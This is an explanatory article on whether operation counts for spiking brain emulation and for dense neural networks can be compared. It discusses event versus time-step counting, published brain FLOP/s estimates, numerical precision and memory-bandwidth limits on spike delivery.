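# Can operation counts for spiking brain emulation and dense neural networks be compared?

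## What are the two kinds of computation being compared?

A spiking emulation simulates a brain's own neurons and connections, with the simulated cells exchanging brief all-or-nothing pulses called spikes. A dense neural network is the kind of artificial network used in image classifiers and chatbots, and nearly all of its computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. Both run on ordinary computers, and researchers measure how much computation each one needs in the same unit, floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have long compared the two figures, usually to ask when computers will be powerful enough to do what a brain does.

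### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals, and a human brain has about 86 billion of them. *Neuronal Dynamics*, a textbook by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, divides a typical neuron into three functional parts. The dendrites collect signals from other cells, the cell body combines them, and a long fibre called the axon carries the output away. The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. A single neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, often connects to more than 10,000 others.

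A spike is a voltage pulse of about 100 millivolts that lasts one or two milliseconds. A given neuron's spikes all look alike, so their shape carries no information, and only their number and timing matter. A programmer can therefore represent whether a neuron fired with a single bit, 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't.

When a spike reaches a synapse, it shifts the voltage across the receiving neuron's membrane, typically by about 1 millivolt. Some synapses raise the voltage and others lower it. Modellers usually represent the expected size of this shift as one number, the synaptic weight (Carlsmith 2020, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*). The receiving neuron fires once its voltage is 20 to 30 millivolts above rest. Gerstner and colleagues estimate that this takes about 20 to 50 incoming spikes within a short window. Brains also signal in other ways, for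 example through chemicals that diffuse between cells, but most current models leave these out.

### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The workhorse of large spiking simulations is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It treats the cell membrane as a simple electrical circuit that stores charge and slowly loses it. *Neuronal Dynamics*' section *Integrate-And-Fire Models* derives the equation from the laws of that circuit:

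τ · du/dt = −(u − u₀) + R · I(t)

Here u is the membrane potential, u₀ its resting value, I(t) the incoming current, R the membrane's resistance and τ a time constant. When u reaches a threshold ϑ, the model records a spike, without simulating the pulse itself, and resets u to a lower value. For a typical neuron τ is about 10 milliseconds, so without further input, the effect of one input falls to roughly 37% of its initial size in that time. This is why the 20 to 50 spikes have to arrive close together.

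A digital computer moves such an equation forward in time steps, often of 0.1 or 1 millisecond. If u measures the distance from rest, a simple version of the update for neuron i is

uᵢ[t+1] = β · uᵢ[t] + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · sⱼ[t]

and then a test: if uᵢ has reached the threshold, neuron i spikes and its potential resets. The leak factor β is about 0.9 for a 1-millisecond step and a 10-millisecond time constant. The weight wᵢⱼ belongs to the synapse from neuron j to neuron i, and sⱼ is 1 if neuron j has just spiked and 0 if it has not. El Filali, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Spiking Neural Network Control of a Flapping-Wing Robot on Resource-Constrained Hardware*, use an update of this form, with an extra variable for the synaptic current, to steer a 26-gram mechanical butterfly.

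Each step involves two kinds of work. The first is updating every neuron, which means computing its leak, testing it against the threshold and perhaps resetting it, whether or not a spike has reached it. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts simulating such a neuron at 4 to 40 floating-point operations per simulated millisecond. A Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, which tracks the ion channels in the membrane, needs from a few hundred to well over a thousand, so the choice of model alone can change an estimate a hundredfold. The second is summing over incoming synapses, which has a counterpart in dense networks.

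### A dense layer

A dense network passes its data through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a list of offsets b and puts each result through some simple function f:

y = f(W · x + b)

For a layer with n inputs and m outputs, the table has m × n weights. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the layer takes about 2mn operations. The program performs all of them regardless of the values in x.

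The synaptic sum in the integrate-and-fire update has the same form. For all neurons at once, it is W · s, where W is a table of synaptic weights and s is a list of spikes. *SuperNeuroMAT* (Date, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for laptops and desktops built around this fact. Its dense mode enters a weight of zero for every pair of neurons without a synapse and multiplies the whole table at every step, because processors do this kind of multiplication very efficiently. A spiking network can therefore run as if it were a dense layer, but s contains only zeros and ones, and in a brain-like network nearly all of them are zeros.

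### What the unit measures

A computer stores a floating-point number as significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. FLOPs is the plural, and FLOP/s means FLOPs per second.

A chip's peak is the most FLOP/s it can do, and its utilisation is the share of that peak that goes into useful work. Nvidia's V100, a processor widely used in 2020, had a peak of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost roughly $10,000. A program that did 10¹³ useful FLOP/s on a V100 would be running at 10% utilisation, but the chip would cost the same as if it were fully used.

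Memory capacity is how many bytes a machine can hold, and memory bandwidth is how many it can move to its processors per second. Either can limit a computation long before processing speed does. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain needs around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which a single high-end graphics processor (GPU) of 2025 could supply. But it also needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and the most that any such GPU held was 288 gigabytes. Holding the simulation would therefore take four to seven GPUs, which would have to pass spikes to each other. For mammalian brains, Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory capacity and the bandwidth of the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks, ahead of processing power.

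Carlsmith's estimates assume that memory and communication are available in whatever amounts the arithmetic requires, without significant overheads, and Carlsmith warns that they don't show which actual computer would be enough. The assumption is a reasonable way to isolate the arithmetic, but memory and communication are the resources that spiking and dense programs use most differently.

### One step of a small network

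Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons, each with a synapse onto every neuron (including itself, to keep the numbers round), and 3 of them spike in a given step. If a step is 1 millisecond, that corresponds to an average of 3 spikes per second per neuron.

The dense calculation goes through the whole table of weights. An event-driven calculation, as El Filali and colleagues describe it, first lists the neurons that have just spiked and then adds up only their columns of weights. It needs no multiplication, because a spike counts as 1 and multiplying a weight by 1 doesn't change it.

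| One step, synaptic input only | Dense | Event-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Weights read | 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| Multiplications | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Additions | about 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| Bytes of weights read, at 4 bytes each | 4,000,000 | 12,000 |

The two methods give the same answer (up to rounding), one with about 2 million FLOPs and the other with 3,000. The same network and model therefore have two correct operation counts that differ by a factor of more than 600. Both methods must also update the neurons, which adds 4,000 to 40,000 FLOPs at the rates above. In the event-driven version of this small network, these updates take more FLOPs than the 3,000 used to process spikes. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, as in cortex, updating neurons and processing spikes would take similar numbers of FLOPs.

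Fewer operations save time on some machines but not on others. On the butterfly robot's $5 microcontroller, the event-driven spiking network took 680 microseconds per decision, compared with 1,059 for a conventional artificial network that had not been optimised. A dense version of the same spiking network was only about as fast as the conventional one, so the gain came from skipping silent neurons. On a GPU, skipping made the computation slower. *Collapse or Preserve* (2026) describes a spiking image network in which about 90% of the spike entries were zero, so skipping them could in theory have made it up to ten times faster. In every configuration, however, picking out the non-zero entries took longer than calculating everything, because it required irregular memory accesses and GPUs are designed for regular ones.

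Even an equal amount of arithmetic can take unequal time. Date and colleagues ran 1,000 fully connected neurons for 100 steps, with learning switched on, in a dense and a "sparse" mode. The sparse mode skips synapses that do not exist, and here all of them existed, so it had nothing to skip. It still took 9.82 seconds against 3.23, since it had to look up the position of each weight as well as use it. (This mode does not skip silent neurons, so the result is no test of event-driven simulation.)

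### Emulation estimates and functional anchors

The two kinds of computation differ in purpose as well as method. Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour at a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but it would not be an emulation, because nothing inside it corresponds to the writer's brain. It would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out.

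An emulation estimate is an estimate of the computation needed to reproduce the brain's mechanisms at a stated level of detail. The usual method is to multiply the number of synapses by the average firing rate and the number of operations per spike. A functional anchor is an estimate of the computation needed to match what the brain can do, by whatever method. One way to get it is to take a part of the brain whose job an artificial system already does fairly well, such as the retina, and scale up from the computation that system uses. Other estimates start from deep-learning programs that recognise images or translate text, whose FLOPs are mostly in dense layers.

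In practice, an emulation estimate can also be used as a functional anchor. Carlsmith, for example, counts the brain's mechanisms to estimate how much computation would be enough for its tasks. This inference is valid if a copy of those mechanisms could perform the tasks, but the copy might use far more computation than the tasks require.

People compare the figures mainly to estimate when AI will match human abilities. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil based well-known forecasts on when affordable hardware would match the brain's computing power. Open Philanthropy, which funded Carlsmith's study, drew on it in a later project that used brain figures to help estimate when it would become feasible to train various AI systems. A common unit is convenient for both purposes because people can plot a brain, a chip and a trained network on one chart.

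Carlsmith doubts, though, that "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" names one definite quantity. In his analogy, someone who knows only a steel bridge wants to build one of bricks. They can ask how many bricks would be enough to span the river, but asking how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to has no answer until they specify what the equivalence is for. Similarly, the
FLOP/s equivalent to the brain might mean the FLOP/s needed to perform the same tasks by any means, or to perform them in a suitably brain-like way, and these amounts could be very different.

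### Three meanings of "commensurable"

Two quantities are commensurable if a common measure applies to both. For operation counts, this could mean at least three things, and showing that the counts are commensurable in one sense may not support an argument that relies on another.

Both counts tally the same kind of operation. Adding a synaptic weight to a membrane potential and adding two numbers in a dense layer can be the same chip instruction. But we need to check what each estimate counts, because some brain estimates count "calculations" or spikes arriving at synapses, while others count FLOPs. The total also depends heavily on whether it includes silent synapses, as the 1,000-neuron network shows.

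A **fixed exchange rate** is a constant that converts one count into the other, as 2.54 converts inches into centimetres. The nominal gap is the ratio of the two FLOP/s figures, and the real gap is the ratio of the machines, energy or money actually needed. If one FLOP of spiking emulation always took as much hardware as, for example, 50 FLOPs of a dense network, we could multiply the nominal gap by a constant to get the real gap. The rate would have to stay the same when the network grew, its neurons fired more often, or the work moved to another chip.

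**Same ranking** means that the larger count always marks the job that needs more hardware. People rely on this meaning when they look at a bar chart and conclude that the taller bar needs the bigger computer. A fixed exchange rate does not guarantee it. At the made-up rate of 50, an emulation that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take as much hardware as a dense network that needs 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. It would therefore need five times as much hardware as a dense network at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, despite performing a tenth as many operations.

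## What do the published figures for the brain count?

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* collects published estimates of the computation in a human brain, which range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. Disagreement about the brain explains only part of this range. Much of the rest comes from what each estimate counts: the chemistry inside cells, updates of simulated synapses, the spikes that reach those synapses, or the operations of an unrelated program that does a similar job.

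### How much detail to simulate

Estimating the computing power needed to emulate a brain first requires deciding which parts of its machinery to reproduce. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed at a series of levels of detail, from crude to extremely fine. Participants in their workshop thought three of these levels were the most plausible. AI Impacts reproduces the figures, along with the earliest year in which Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy a powerful enough supercomputer.

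| Level | What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | Neurons, synapses and spikes | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 |
| Metabolome | Chemical concentrations as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 |

Most participants in an informal poll put the necessary level between the first row and the last, a range that spans a factor of ten million. Carlsmith suspects that the participants were unrepresentative. The full chart covers a wider range, from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules.

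In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still treated the necessary level of detail as an open empirical question. They estimated about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a mouse brain. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons and a human brain has around 1,200 times as many, so if the required computation grew in proportion to the number of neurons, a human brain would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This rough estimate is a tenth of Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 figure for a spiking network.

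### An anchor made of spikes

The best-known functional anchor is probably Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith arrives at it by counting spikes in the brain:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOPs per spike

Multiplying the first two terms gives the number of synaptic events per second. A synaptic event is the delivery of one spike across one connection to one receiving neuron, which Carlsmith calls a "spike through synapse". Most estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain fall between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Carlsmith uses an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, whereas many of the neuroscientists he interviewed tended to use 1 to 10.

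His main reason is that spikes take a lot of energy to produce. Lennie (2003) calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Lennie's own estimate for the cortex was 0.16. Electrode recordings may overstate the average rate because they tend to pick up the most active cells and can easily miss neurons that rarely fire. At these rates, there are between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second.

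Carlsmith's low estimate is 1 FLOP per synaptic event, to add the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's membrane potential. His high estimate is 100 FLOPs, which would cover Rahul Sarpeshkar's proposal of 40 FLOPs for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, with some room for complications nobody has thought of. Carlsmith makes similar allowances for learning and for updating the neurons themselves. Adding all three would roughly triple the total, which he ignores because he is working in powers of ten. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, and gives less than a 10% chance that they require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

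The method is much older than Carlsmith's study, which lists many earlier uses of it. Five of them, by Ralph Merkle, Robert Freitas, Nick Bostrom, Ray Kurzweil and Max Tegmark, show how the answer depends on the inputs.

| Estimate | Synapses | Events per second at each | Cost of an event | Result per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle 1989 | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 operation | 10¹⁶ operations |
| Freitas 1996 | 10¹³ | 10 | 1 bit, with 64 bits to a FLOP | about 10¹² FLOPs |
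| Bostrom 1998 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 bits, each counted as an operation | about 10¹⁷ operations |
| Kurzweil 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 calculation | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations |
| Tegmark 2017 | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 FLOP | 10¹⁵ FLOPs |

The same procedure gives results that differ by a factor of about 100,000. The units differ too, and people who later put such numbers on one chart usually treat an "operation" or a "calculation" as a FLOP. Similar results from this list don't confirm each other because, as Carlsmith points out, none of these estimates is a good guide if counting spikes is the wrong approach.

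An emulation estimate and a functional anchor can both be counts of activity at the same synapses. The thousandfold gap between Sandberg and Bostrom's 10¹⁸ and Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ may partly reflect differences in how they count inactive synapses, so it doesn't by itself show that copying the brain takes a thousand times as much computation as matching its abilities.

### Counting events and counting time steps

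If a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, each receives 1 spike per second, and processing a spike takes 1 FLOP, then counting synaptic events gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. For the same brain and the same behaviour, a program that instead updates every synapse once per simulated millisecond, also at 1 FLOP per update, gives a count of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 1,000 times as many.

In general, let S be the number of synapses, r the average firing rate, Δt the time step and c the FLOPs per event or update. Then

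events: S × r × c

time steps: S × c / Δt

ratio of the second to the first: 1 / (r × Δt)

The number of synapses and the number of operations per update cancel, leaving r × Δt, which is roughly the fraction of synapses that receive a spike in any one step. If one synapse in a thousand receives a spike, a program that updates all of them does a thousand times as many updates as necessary.

| Average firing rate | Ratio with 1 ms steps | Ratio with 0.1 ms steps |
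|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per second | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 per second | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 per second | 100 | 1,000 |

The thousand-neuron network described earlier had 3 spikes per step, so r × Δt was 0.003 and the ratio was 333. The dense calculation also performed a multiplication for every addition, which doubled the ratio to more than 600.

The event count depends directly on the firing rate, which neuroscientists know only to within a factor of ten or more. The time-step count does not include the firing rate, so it is the same for a brain in which every neuron is silent as for one having a seizure. It depends instead on a setting the programmer chooses, which is not obviously better or worse than depending on an uncertain firing rate.

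Sandberg and Bostrom counted time steps. Carlsmith notes in an endnote that their 10¹⁸ for a spiking network doesn't seem to fit the method they use elsewhere in the same chart, which multiplies the number of simulated entities by the FLOPs for each and by the steps per second. For the spiking network, that would give 10¹⁵ × 10 × 10³, or 10¹⁹, ten times the published figure. He also thinks the chart's estimates were very rough in general. If we count events instead, with the same entities, the same 10 FLOPs and 1 spike per second, the result is 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, comfortably inside Carlsmith's range for matching the brain's abilities. Most of the apparent thousandfold difference between emulating a brain and matching its abilities disappears when we count events for both.

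The right convention for a given model depends on whether anything at a synapse changes between spikes. If the synapse is just a fixed weight, it needs no update in a millisecond without a spike, so it is reasonable to count no operations for it then. Carlsmith calls this the "sparse FLOPs assumption". Some quantities change between spikes, but predictably. If a synapse's effect fades exponentially, for instance, a program can wait until the next spike and then apply all the accumulated fading with one multiplication.

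Other quantities might need updating even when no spikes arrive. Some forms of learning may depend on variables that keep interacting inside the synapse between spikes. Electrical synapses also pass current directly from one cell to another all the time. One expert told Carlsmith that a simulation can treat these as connections that update at every step. In that case, they would have to be about a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses to avoid dominating the total. If event counting is wrong in every case, Carlsmith's starting estimate rises from 10¹³–10¹⁵ FLOP/s to 10¹⁷–10¹⁸ FLOP/s, before he adds anything for complicated synapses.

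Simulators often mix the two conventions. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009), for example, updated each neuron at every step of their large cortical simulation but processed a synapse only when a spike reached it. This seems the natural choice when neurons leak continuously and synapses don't, but it means that the number of operations for updating neurons is no longer negligible.

### The cost of one neuron

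The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many synapses as neurons, but a program may update each neuron about 1,000 times for every spike that a synapse receives. The total number of operations can therefore depend mostly on the choice of neuron model.

*Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004) estimates the FLOPs that several neuron models need per simulated millisecond. Carlsmith scales these estimates up to 10¹¹ neurons and adds a few others.

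| Neuron model | FLOPs per simulated ms | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Unit from a dense network, updated every 10 ms | 0.1 | 10¹³ |
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 to 13 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Izhikevich's own model | 13 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1,200 | about 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network trained to imitate a cortical neuron | 2 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10²¹ |

Izhikevich argued against the simple integrate-and-fire model because it can't reproduce some common behaviours, such as firing quickly at first and then slowing down under a steady input. His own two-equation model reproduces them with about the same number of FLOPs. Carlsmith considers this model a decent default, though he relies on Izhikevich's counts and hasn't verified them. He thinks modelling every neuron in the brain with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations would probably add more detail than the brain's tasks require.

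These numbers depend on the time step and the method of solving the equations as well as on the model. Hansel and colleagues (1998) found that standard methods need very small steps to reproduce how large integrate-and-fire networks synchronise, and Carlsmith gives 0.001 milliseconds as an example. At 5 FLOPs per step, the integrate-and-fire neuron would then need 5,000 FLOPs per simulated millisecond, four times as many as the Hodgkin–Huxley neuron in the table. Other researchers get useful results from integrate-and-fire networks with steps of one millisecond. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser on Carlsmith's study, suggested that the count could be reduced by collecting a neuron's inputs over several steps and then working out all at once which spikes it would have fired.

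The counting convention can reverse the conclusion of an argument about biology. Many neuroscientists think that dendrites process signals before these reach the cell body, and Carlsmith asks how much computation this would add. He compares a plain neuron that sums 1,000 inputs with one whose dendrites first sum and transform them in 10 groups of 100. If each input takes 1 FLOP at every step and each transformation takes 10, the plain neuron needs 1,010 FLOPs per step and the grouped one 1,120, so dendritic processing appears to add only about 11%.

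At 1 spike per second, though, only about one of those 1,000 inputs carries a spike in a given millisecond. An event count assigns the plain neuron 1 FLOP for that spike and 10 for its final transformation, or 11 in total. The ten groups still add 110 FLOPs if the program has to evaluate them at every step, so the neuron with dendrites now requires eleven times as many FLOPs as the plain one. Carlsmith notes that with 100 or 1,000 groups, the increase could be a factor of 100 or 1,000. The argument that dendrites add little computation relative to the synapses therefore depends on counting operations for silent synapses.

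The last row of the table has a different origin from the others. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained an artificial network to predict the output of a very detailed biophysical model of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers, which take about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for a single cell. A brain estimate scaled up from this result counts the operations of an artificial network multiplying numbers. We can't tell from the label "brain FLOP/s" which kind of computation a figure describes.

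Carlsmith takes this result as interesting evidence for high estimates but gives it little weight. A smaller network might suffice, and Beniaguev and colleagues themselves thought that likely. The size of the network also does not establish what the neuron can do, just as forecasters may need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane without the hurricane being able to do a supercomputer's work.

### How many bits are in an operation?

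A FLOP count usually doesn't specify the precision of the numbers involved. A standard floating-point number takes up 32 bits, and a half-precision number 16. Neurons seem to need less precision than either. Carlsmith cites one estimate of 6 to 7 bits for a membrane potential and another of at least 4.7 bits for the strength of a synapse, while some theorists think that certain synapses have only two distinguishable strengths. He guesses that 8 bits would be enough. His basic estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for synapses is therefore in 8-bit operations, which are easier for hardware to perform than standard 32-bit operations.

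Freitas's figure in the earlier table shows how much this can change an estimate. He assigned one bit to each synaptic event, which gave 10¹⁴ bits per second, and then divided by 64 because the largest supercomputers of the time used 64-bit numbers. The result was a little over 10¹² FLOP/s. If he had counted one addition per event, as Carlsmith does, he would have got 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Dividing by the word length is hard to justify, because a processor generally can't add 64 unrelated one-bit signals to 64 different neurons with one floating-point addition.

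Precision also determines how much memory the weights need. Storing 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic weights takes 100 to 1,000 terabytes at 8 bits each and four times as much at 32 bits, but the number of operations stays the same.

### Anchors taken from working systems

Other functional anchors scale up from a machine that already does part of the brain's job, with a correction if the machine does it less well than the brain. The classic example is Hans Moravec's estimate from the retina, the tissue at the back of the eye that does the first stage of visual processing.

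Moravec assumed that the retina's main tasks are to detect edges and motion. From experience with robot vision, he put each such detection at about 100 calculations. The optic nerve has a million fibres, each reporting on its own patch of the visual field, and he allowed ten detections per second for each:

10⁶ fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

Moravec estimated that the brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina, rounded this to 100,000, and arrived at 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain. Unlike most of the figures so far, this one doesn't depend on assumptions about spikes or synapses. Carlsmith finds that scaling by neurons instead would give 10¹² to 10¹³, and scaling by synapses would give 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Moravec preferred weight and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, while Sandberg preferred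 to count neurons.

The choice of task affects the estimate even more than the choice of scaling. Researchers have since trained artificial networks to predict the spikes that the retina sends down the optic nerve. Carlsmith estimates that two of these networks would need 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaled up to the whole brain, these figures imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The estimates differ partly because the retina does more than Moravec allowed for, such as anticipating motion and adjusting to changes in light. Reproducing a cell's exact spikes is also more demanding than finding the edges in a picture, and it is closer to emulation. Carlsmith considers the higher numbers weak evidence, because nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large and he is unsure how they would scale to a full retina.

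Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) applies the same approach to deep learning. It cites a speech recogniser that runs on about 10⁹ FLOP/s. If recognising speech takes at least 0.1% of the brain, the whole brain corresponds to at most 10¹² FLOP/s. It also cites Google's translation system, which needs about 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second. If translation takes 1% of the brain, the whole brain corresponds to about 10¹³ FLOP/s. From several such comparisons, Drexler concludes that a machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity.

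The FLOPs in these comparisons are easy to check, since anyone can count the operations in a published network. The estimate of how much of the brain does a comparable task is less reliable. Carlsmith made one such comparison with an image classifier that uses 10⁹ FLOPs per picture, running at ten pictures per second. He guessed that 0.3% to 10% of the visual cortex does something comparable, and that the classifier would have to be 10 to 1,000 times bigger to see as well as a person. His estimates ranged from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He admits that he more or less made up the largest correction, and he doubts whether the question about the visual cortex has an answer.

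These comparisons also treat zeros differently from the spike counts, because a deep network's operation count normally includes multiplications by zero. Carlsmith notices the mismatch himself and says that the classifier's figure would be lower if he counted it in the same way. The chip company Cerebras estimates that 50% to 98% of the multiplications in deep learning are wasted on conventional hardware, which would mean a reduction of between 2 and 50 times. A chart with Carlsmith's spike-based range next to Drexler's comparisons therefore shows one count without zeros and another with them. (Estimates can avoid counting operations in the brain altogether, as AI Impacts does by converting from the brain's communication rate.)

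### Enough arithmetic for an ideal computer

Carlsmith assumed ample memory and communication and concentrated on FLOP/s for a practical reason, which was that the Open Philanthropy project on training AI systems needed brain estimates in that unit. His more principled reason was that a computation with a deadline must still finish its arithmetic in time, however good the memory is.

The assumption has a limit, because memory and arithmetic can partly replace each other. With enough memory, a computer could store the right response to every possible input in a table and look it up with almost no arithmetic. Carlsmith therefore assumes that memory is adequate but not unrealistically abundant. A program can also use extra operations to save memory. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synaptic weights, so his program regenerated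 the connections at every time step. The number of FLOPs in such a simulation therefore depends partly on the computer that runs it.

Carlsmith's own numbers show that a buyer can't use his estimates to work out which real machine would be enough. His central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s equals the peak of ten V100 processors. But a V100 holds about 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes, so storing 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses at one byte each would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 of them. At the prices of the time, ten V100s would have cost about $100,000, and enough to store the synapses would have cost at least $30 million. The larger cluster would also have to pass data between thousands of chips.

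Even on an ideal computer, a figure that is large enough may be far larger than necessary. Carlsmith's bridge analogy also applies here. If the existing bridge is made of 100,000 bricks, a builder knows that 100,000 are enough to cross the river, but not whether a better design would need only 10,000.

Carlsmith illustrates how large the excess might be by applying the method to a V100, a chip whose capacity is known. A V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. An investigator who didn't understand the chip might count 1 FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that it performs 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10¹⁴, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses could overstate what the brain's tasks require in the same way. It could also understate the requirement if models built from simple synapses and neurons can't perform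 those tasks at all.

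## Why does spiking simulation leave most of a chip's arithmetic idle?

Delivering a spike to a neuron takes only one addition. But the program first has to look up which number to add, which neuron to add it to and when, and moving this data takes much longer than adding. In the time a modern GPU needs to move the data for one delivery, its ordinary arithmetic units could do about 300 operations. Carlsmith leaves this time out by assuming ample memory and communication.

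### One step of a simulation

Most large simulators repeat the same short cycle. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, describe it for a simulator they wrote for Graphcore's IPU, a machine-learning chip in which each of the 1,472 cores has a small, fast memory of its own. They tested it on the cortical microcircuit benchmark (PD14), which Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014. PD14 models the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex with 77,169 integrate-and-fire neurons and about 300 million synapses, and it advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. The cycle has four phases:

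1. **Update.** Each core moves its own neurons forward by one step and records which of them fired.
2. **Collocate.** The cores pack the index numbers of the neurons that fired into short lists.
3. **Communicate.** The cores send each list to wherever the outgoing synapses of those neurons are.
4. **Deliver.** The receiving cores look up the synapses and add their weights to the inputs of the target neurons.

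Spikes take time to travel, so a neuron can't affect any other until the shortest delay in the network has passed. Simulators therefore only need to exchange spikes once per interval of that length. In PD14 the shortest delay is a single step, so all four phases happen 10,000 times per simulated second.

The delivery phase matters most here. Suppose neuron 512 has just fired and its number arrives at a core. The core uses the number as a position in a lookup table, where it finds the start and end of neuron 512's entries in a long list of synapses. Each entry takes 7 bytes, with 4 for the weight, 1 for the delay and 2 for the number of the target neuron. If the first entry has a delay of 15 steps and leads to neuron 40, the core can't apply the weight yet, because the spike is not due for another 1.5 milliseconds. Neuron 40 therefore has a ring buffer, a row of 60 slots for the next 60 steps,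 which the program reuses in rotation. The core reads the number in the slot 15 places ahead of the current one, adds the weight and writes the sum back. It then moves on to neuron 512's next synapse. Fifteen steps later, the update phase reads the slot and feeds the total into neuron 40.

An average neuron in PD14 fires 3.2 times per second and has 3,880 outgoing synapses. About 25 neurons therefore fire in each step, causing about 96,000 synaptic events and as many additions. Updating all 77,169 neurons takes about 386,000 FLOPs at Izhikevich's lowest figure of 5 per neuron, or about four-fifths of the arithmetic. Yet Schöfmann and colleagues found that updating took the least time of the four phases and delivery took the most, so FLOP counts poorly predict how long each phase takes, even within one program on one chip.

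### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

The arithmetic intensity of a program is the number of FLOPs it does for each byte it moves to or from memory. For one synaptic event, the program reads 7 bytes of synapse data, reads a 4-byte slot in the buffer, does one addition and writes the 4 bytes back:

1 FLOP / (7 + 4 + 4) bytes ≈ 0.07 FLOP per byte

(This leaves out the lookup table, which the program consults once per spike and not once per synapse.)

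The roofline model, which Samuel Williams and colleagues introduced in 2009, turns this number into a speed limit. Cremonesi, Hager and colleagues (2019), in *Analytic Performance Modeling and Analysis of Detailed Neuron Simulations*, call it the textbook way of predicting a program's speed from the specifications of the hardware:

attainable FLOP/s = the lesser of peak and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

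If memory can supply 100 bytes per second and a program does 2 FLOPs per byte, the program can't exceed 200 FLOP/s, whatever the processor's peak. On a graph of speed against intensity (FLOPs per byte), the limit rises in a straight line until it reaches the processor's peak, then stays flat. The bend is at the chip's balance, which is its peak divided by its memory bandwidth. A program with a lower intensity is memory-bound.

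Nvidia rates the memory bandwidth of its H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, at 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second. The chip's ordinary circuits can do at most about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, and its special matrix units can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ on 16-bit numbers. At 1 FLOP per 15 bytes, memory bandwidth limits spike delivery to 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, whichever circuits it uses.

| H100 circuits | Peak FLOP/s | Balance (FLOP per byte) | Ceiling for spike delivery, as a share of peak |
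|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 32-bit | 6.7 × 10¹³ | 20 | 0.3% |
| Matrix units, 16-bit | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | about 300 | 0.02% |

Nvidia's newer B200 has more than twice the bandwidth and peak matrix throughput, so the last row would be nearly the same for it.

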